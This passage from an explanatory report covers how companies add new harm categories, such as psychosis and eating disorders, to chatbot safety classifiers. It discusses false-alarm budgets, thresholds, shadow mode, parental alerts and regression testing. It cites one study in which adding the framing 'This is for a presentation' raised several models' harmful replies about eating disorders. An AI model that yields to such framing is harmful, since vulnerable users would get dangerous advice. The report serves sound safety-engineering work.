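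4. Reduce the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Keep measuring, and make more changes where they are needed.

The results are about ChatGPT's replies. In the table, a poor reply is one that didn't fully follow OpenAI's guidance or that clinicians rated as undesirable.

| Area | Fall in poor replies in live traffic | Fall in poor replies as rated by clinicians | Good replies in automated tests, August to October |
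|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated scores rose most in the new areas, but they probably exaggerate the improvement. Some of the failures that OpenAI built the tests around will have happened by chance, so almost any new version would have done better on them. The clinicians' ratings, which cover more than 1,800 replies, are the most independent evidence. But they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

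OpenAI estimated how common each problem is but published no recall or precision for the systems that found the conversations, so none of these figures measures detection. The fall measured in live traffic presumably covers only conversations that those systems could find. If they mostly found people who described their delusions openly, the fall is little evidence about users who only hinted at them.

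### Why new areas are harder

OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in only 0.01% of messages. At that rate, the detector in the earlier threshold example, with 99% recall and a 0.8% false-positive rate, had a precision of about 1%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16% to match the 6% precision it reached for suicide.

A new detector is unlikely to be that accurate at first. The team has few labelled examples and little experience of which messages the model will misclassify. Harmless messages may also be harder to tell apart from true cases, because many new categories concern ordinary parts of life. Someone who writes that God spoke to them last night may be psychotic or may be describing an ordinary religious experience. Millions of people ask chatbots about food, weight and exercise, and very few of them are in danger.

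### How false alarms add up

A false-positive rate that is tolerable for one category can become intolerable when several categories share it. Suppose a company has eight categories, each of which wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. If they all flag different messages, together they flag 0.8%. For a harmless conversation of 20 messages with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

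1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰ = 15%

With only one category, it would be 2%.

In practice, the categories' errors overlap, so the total is usually lower. A novelist's scene about a starving prisoner might be flagged for violence, self-harm and eating disorders at once. If all eight categories made the same mistakes, the combined false alarm rate would still be 0.1%. The number to track is therefore how many harmless messages only the new category flags.

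*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes an open classifier from the company Reflection. The classifier scores each request for 14 kinds of harmful content and flags it if any score reaches 0.5. At that setting, it flagged 11.6% of the safe requests in the company's test, many of which were deliberately difficult. If errors were independent and equally common across the 14 categories, a false-positive rate of about 0.9% in each would produce that total.

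Categories also overlap in the true cases they catch. With a stricter threshold, Iris caught 1,162 harmful requests, 48 of them only because the score for a different category was high enough. A new category may find fewer new people than its recall suggests, since existing categories will already have caught some of the people it detects.

### Dividing a budget of false alarms

Reviewers can read only so many flags, and users will tolerate only so many needless banners. These limits cap the total number of false alarms the company can allow across all categories of harm.

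Suppose the reviewers can handle 4,000 false alarms in every million messages. The figures below for suicide and psychosis are invented, and those for suicide come from the example classifier used earlier to compare thresholds.

| False alarms for suicide | False alarms for psychosis | Suicide cases found (of 500) | Psychosis cases found (of 100) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 60 |
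| 1,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 80 |

If the classifiers are allowed 2,000 more false alarms for psychosis and 2,000 fewer for suicide risk, they detect 20 more people with signs of psychosis but miss 50 more with signs of suicide risk. This change makes sense only if responding to a psychosis case does more than two and a half times as much good as responding to a suicide-risk case.

Allowing no false alarms for psychosis would also be a mistake. Raising the suicide detector's false alarms from 3,000 to 4,000 would find only about nine more people. Allowing those 1,000 false alarms on a psychosis detector instead would find 60, because a new detector catches the easiest cases first. A company with a fixed limit on total false alarms should keep shifting them to the detector where the next thousand would do the most good.

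If a company uses the same threshold for every category, it chooses how many cases of each harm to miss without noticing. Ovalle and colleagues set one threshold for all of Iris's categories so that Iris flagged at most 5% of safe requests. Iris caught 88% of harmful requests about grooming and coercive control, 75% of those about self-harm and 61% of those about chemical weapons. They point out that teams can instead set a different threshold and response for each kind of harm.

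### The procedure and when to stop

The table lists the steps in an order that keeps mistakes small. For each step, it gives a result that should stop the team from continuing, though stopping may only mean returning to an earlier step.

| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Define the harm and its look-alikes | Trained labellers still disagree after several revisions |
| Estimate prevalence from a sample | Even a good detector would have too little precision for the mildest response |
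| Collect true cases and hard negatives | There are too few true cases for a separate test, or they all come from one source |
| Run in shadow mode | The flags exceed the budget, or too few of them are correct |
| Set a separate threshold | No threshold gives useful recall within the budget |
| Begin with the mildest response | Harmless users get noticeably worse answers |
| Widen to stronger responses | Reviewers can't keep up, alerts cause harm, or detection of older categories gets worse |

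Eating disorders are a good example of the whole procedure because they can kill, though usually not within a day, and because harmless talk about food is very common.

### Defining disordered eating

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a model that applies written policies and found a policy format that works for both people and models. Each policy has a definition, a list of what to include, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. For eating disorders, the first three parts might read: "The user describes eating or avoiding food in a way that is harming them now and that they feel unable to stop. Include signs of physical danger such as fainting, chest pain or confusion. Exclude religious fasting, medical diets and past illness, unless the user describes the same loss of control today."

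Pairs of messages can serve as the borderline examples.

| Possible sign | Look-alike |
|---|---|
| "I fainted again at practice and I still can't let myself eat." | "I'm fasting for Ramadan and felt faint at work." |
| "I said I'd already eaten. I can't do dinner with people watching." | "I said I'd already eaten. Her cooking is terrible." |
| "My doctor is scared by how much I've lost, and I still look disgusting." | "I've lost weight on the new tablets and my doctor is pleased." |

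The person who felt faint during Ramadan may also need medical advice, but not from an eating-disorder service. A separate level for physical danger would help, because a user with chest pain needs a doctor quickly whatever the cause.

Chakrabarti and colleagues looked for vague wording by having a language model paraphrase each policy. "Harming them now", for instance, might mean fainting under one wording and unhappiness under the other. A second system labelled the same texts under both versions, and people read only those whose labels differed. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

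This method finds ambiguity but not mistakes. For example, both versions might exclude all athletes, even though some athletes have eating disorders. The team therefore still needs clinicians to review the definition, as in OpenAI's third step. Chakrabarti and colleagues also avoided rules that depend on a writer's intentions, because labellers have to guess what those are. This is difficult for eating disorders, where motive often separates illness from a diet. The definition above avoids this problem partly by using whether users say they feel unable to stop.

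### Estimating prevalence and collecting examples

If one message in 10,000 shows signs of disordered eating, a random sample of 100,000 messages will contain about ten such messages. Reading all 100,000 would still give a poor estimate of the rate, because finding ten cases is compatible with a true rate between 0.005% and 0.018%.

Sampling where cases are likely to be is quicker. Suppose a simple filter finds that 2% of messages mention food, weight or exercise. Clinicians read 5,000 of these, with the surrounding conversation, and find 25 true cases, or 0.5%. That is 0.01% of all messages, with a range of about 0.006% to 0.015%. This estimate is better and takes a twentieth of the reading. But it is a lower limit, because the filter excludes anyone who writes only "I'm so cold all the time and my hair is coming out".

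The team can now check whether the project is feasible. If 100 in every million messages are true cases, a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 90 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of about 8%. That precision is enough for a more careful reply or a banner but far too low for an automatic message to a parent.

Twenty-five cases are too few for training, so the team will need more from clinicians playing patients, users who agree to share conversations, and support forums. It should set aside at least 100 cases for the final test. If the classifier finds 90 of 100, its true recall could still plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The hard negatives should cover fasting, sport, medication, cooking, recovery and worried parents. General messages about diet, like those Nelson and colleagues used to test Verily's filter, are too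 easy to be the only negatives.

Reusing training data labelled for older categories can cause a subtle error. A message labelled "suicide risk" two years ago has no label for eating disorders, because nobody looked for them. If the team counts the missing label as "no", it may teach the classifier that suicidal people don't have eating disorders, although many do. To avoid this problem with Iris, Ovalle and colleagues left most of the unlabelled categories out of the training calculation for each harmful example. They marked at most one as "no", always a category unrelated to the known harm.

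### Retraining a classifier or rewriting a policy

The team can train a classifier on these examples, or it can add the new definition to the written policy given to a model that takes one as input. Adding the definition is much faster, but it may be hard to keep the resulting detector within a strict limit on false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues gave Iris's policy to both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests. The smaller model caught 66% of harmful requests and the larger caught 62%, while Iris, which had been trained to apply the policy, caught 79%. The reasoning models' scores clustered near 0 and 1, as they may have done in MindGuard's test, so raising the threshold discarded many true cases. The test favoured Iris, because Reflection wrote the policy and built both the test and the classifier.

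These were all harms on which Iris had trained. A team that adds a category needs to know how well a model handles a harm it has never met, and the evidence on that is thinner:

| Source | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SingGuard* (2026) | The rules, at the moment of use | Accuracy of 65% before special training and 74% after it |
| *UniGuard* (2026) | The training, which now included written policies | A score of 70.3, up from 64.8, on tests from the same field, but only minor gains on two others |
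| Chakrabarti and colleagues | The policy, within seven kinds of harm seen in training | F1 of 88% for self-harm and 73% for harassment |
| *SafeVision* (2025) | The kind of harm, with eight image categories absent from training | SafeVision, a specialised safety model, did about as well as general-purpose models, but other specialised models did much worse |
| *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) | The kind of harm, with toxic language left out of the training data | Over 98% blocked when the prompt had enough examples of other harmful text |

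The first result shows that adding a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. SingGuard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, was trained on examples in which the same content was safe under one rule and unsafe under another, to teach it to apply the rule it was given. It still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The high figure for toxic language counts only harmful texts blocked, not false alarms. Insults also probably resemble other harmful text more than a hint of anorexia does.

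None of these results covers an urgent mental-health risk that was new to the model. The image results show that specialised models vary widely in how well they detect harms they weren't trained on, so a team can't assume that its existing classifier will detect a new harm. A reasonable start is to give a general-purpose model a written policy and a few examples. Once reviewers have confirmed a few hundred cases, the team can train a classifier on them and on cases from other sources. Labelling the cases takes far more work than training the classifier, which need not require much computing power. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a classifier that runs on ready-made embeddings, takes up 3.2 megabytes and performs about as well as a retrained model with 8 billion parameters.

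A third option is to edit a library of past decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a system at the social network Xiaohongshu that looks up the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. When the policy changes, staff relabel or add cases without changing the model. The researchers set each case's similarity threshold by checking its effect on both recall and false alarms. Precision reached as much as 86.8% and recall 90.1% in a test on posts about hostility between men and women, where a policy change had given 10,000 of 50,000 posts new labels. However, this test involved revising a known harm rather than adding a new one. The system also sends a post to human review when no case is similar enough, so a chatbot company would need many harmless cases in its library to keep recipes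 and computer code out of the review queue.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new detector scores live messages and the system records its flags, but nothing changes for the user. This gives teams their first chance to see how the detector behaves on ordinary traffic. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat a classifier's default threshold only as a starting point and to choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations, because false-positive rates may differ from those in published tests.

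Suppose the eating-disorder detector flags 1,090 of a million messages in a day. Reviewers read a random 400 of the flags and confirm 33, so precision is about 8%, with a range of roughly 6% to 11%. Existing categories had already flagged 300 of the 1,090, so the new category adds 790. The system should also record scores below the provisional threshold so that the team can work out, without rerunning the trial, what a lower threshold would have done.

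The trial should last long enough to include unusual periods. A detector that looks precise in October may flag thousands of people in January, when many start diets, and more during Ramadan, when many fast. If flags double in one of these periods but confirmed cases don't rise, the team needs more hard negatives.

Shadow mode can't measure recall, because reviewers see only what the detector flagged, and it can't show how users would react to a response. It also creates an ethical problem, because a reviewer may read that someone has collapsed while the system is set not to respond. The company should decide in advance that reviewers will use its existing emergency response in such cases. It should also keep the trial short, because strangers are reading private conversations and may not help anyone by doing so.

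### The threshold and the first response

Because the consequences of mistakes differ, the new category needs its own threshold, even if it shares a model with the old ones. If reviewers read all 1,090 flags a day at ten minutes each, the company would need about eight of them on duty around the clock. The strict setting for suicide in the earlier example needed ten reviewers, so adding the new category would nearly double the team to find 90 people, few of whom would be in immediate danger.

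Models can reply more carefully without reviewers, and their replies in this area could improve a lot. Stamatis and colleagues tested several models with prompts about eating disorders and about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Eating disorders, with "This is for a presentation" added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
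| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 52% |

Every model did worse on eating disorders than on the other kind of harm. The researchers tested the GPT models through OpenAI's developer interface, without any extra safeguards ChatGPT has, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. But the gap appears within each model, so neither fact is likely to explain it. Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026), in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, also warn that chatbots' advice to people with eating disorders could make the disorders worse.

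After a flag, the chatbot could stop offering weight targets, ask whether the user has felt faint, and suggest a doctor or an eating-disorder helpline. It should add a suicide hotline only if the user also mentions suicide. If the user reports chest pain or a collapse, it should direct them to emergency care. If the flag is a false alarm, a person who is fasting would get an unnecessary question about feeling faint.

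The company should first test the new replies on ordinary requests. If someone who asks for a marathon training diet gets a lecture on body image, the threshold is too low or the guidance is too heavy-handed. Once harmless users get appropriate replies, the company can add a banner.

### OpenAI's eating-disorder alerts

OpenAI has also expanded its alerts to parents, which are a much stronger response. At the start of August 2026, its *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed two reasons for alerting the parent of a teenager with a linked account: a serious self-harm concern and a ban for conversations about violence. On 18 August, OpenAI added notifications about eating disorders and promised to limit what they share (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

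OpenAI's later help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, explains that trained reviewers must identify behaviours that "may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern" before a parent is alerted. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and links to support, but includes no part of the conversation. These alerts cover only ordinary chats, not OpenAI's Work and Codex tools, and the company warns that they aren't real-time monitoring.

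The wording requires a "serious" concern for self-harm, but only behaviours that could signal an eating disorder. OpenAI may have set a lower threshold for eating disorders on purpose, since families can help most before a teenager is in medical danger, or the wording may be loose. A low threshold would be risky because a parent who criticises a child's weight may be part of the problem, and an alert could lead to arguments at every meal. Reviewers should look for such criticism as well as signs of abuse.

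OpenAI hasn't published the precision of these alerts. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed unknowns that included how long notifications take and how often the system fails to send them. The institute later staged conversations about disordered eating on new accounts and received no alerts, though OpenAI disputes that test. OpenAI has added eating disorders to its published evaluations for users under 18, but those test how the model performs, not whether an alert reaches a parent.

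Each of OpenAI's safeguards covers a different set of harms. Parental alerts cover self-harm, disordered eating and bans for violence. Trusted Contact covers suicide, and the safety summaries introduced in May 2026 cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The help page lists no parental alert for psychosis or mania, although OpenAI has been training ChatGPT to respond better to both since 2025. So when a company says it has added a harm, it may have added it to only one safeguard.

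### Checking that the old categories still work

Retraining a shared model to add a category can change its scores for every category, including suicide. If a model instead classifies messages by reading a written policy, lengthening the policy can make it less reliable on the older parts. If each message can have only one label, a message from a suicidal user who has stopped eating may get the new eating-disorder label and go to a slower queue.

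To check for such losses, the team should keep a fixed test set for each old category and run the old and new versions on the same messages. Suppose the old version found 450 of 500 suicide cases and the new one finds 440. The team should count the cases lost and gained, because a fall in recall from 90% to 88% looks like noise on its own. If the new version lost 14 cases and gained 4, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. The team should then read the 14 lost messages, which may have something in common, such as a mention of food.

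In October 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT's replies from an updated model on 11 older categories and two new ones. The share of acceptable replies rose in ten of the older categories, including self-harm instructions, where it went from 80.5% to 89.0%. It fell slightly for extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%, but OpenAI didn't say how many test cases each category had, so the fall could be due to chance. Accuracy on a separate test of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. Any team adding a category to a detector could test the old and new categories in the same way, measuring recall and false alarms instead of the quality of replies.

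An even safer option is to leave the old detector unchanged and train a separate small classifier for the new category on top of fixed embeddings. Training it can't change any score for suicide. The two categories would still share reviewers, so the company should also compare how long suicide flags wait for review before and after the launch. If the wait grows from ten minutes to forty, the new category has delayed the review of suicide flags, even though every test score is the same.
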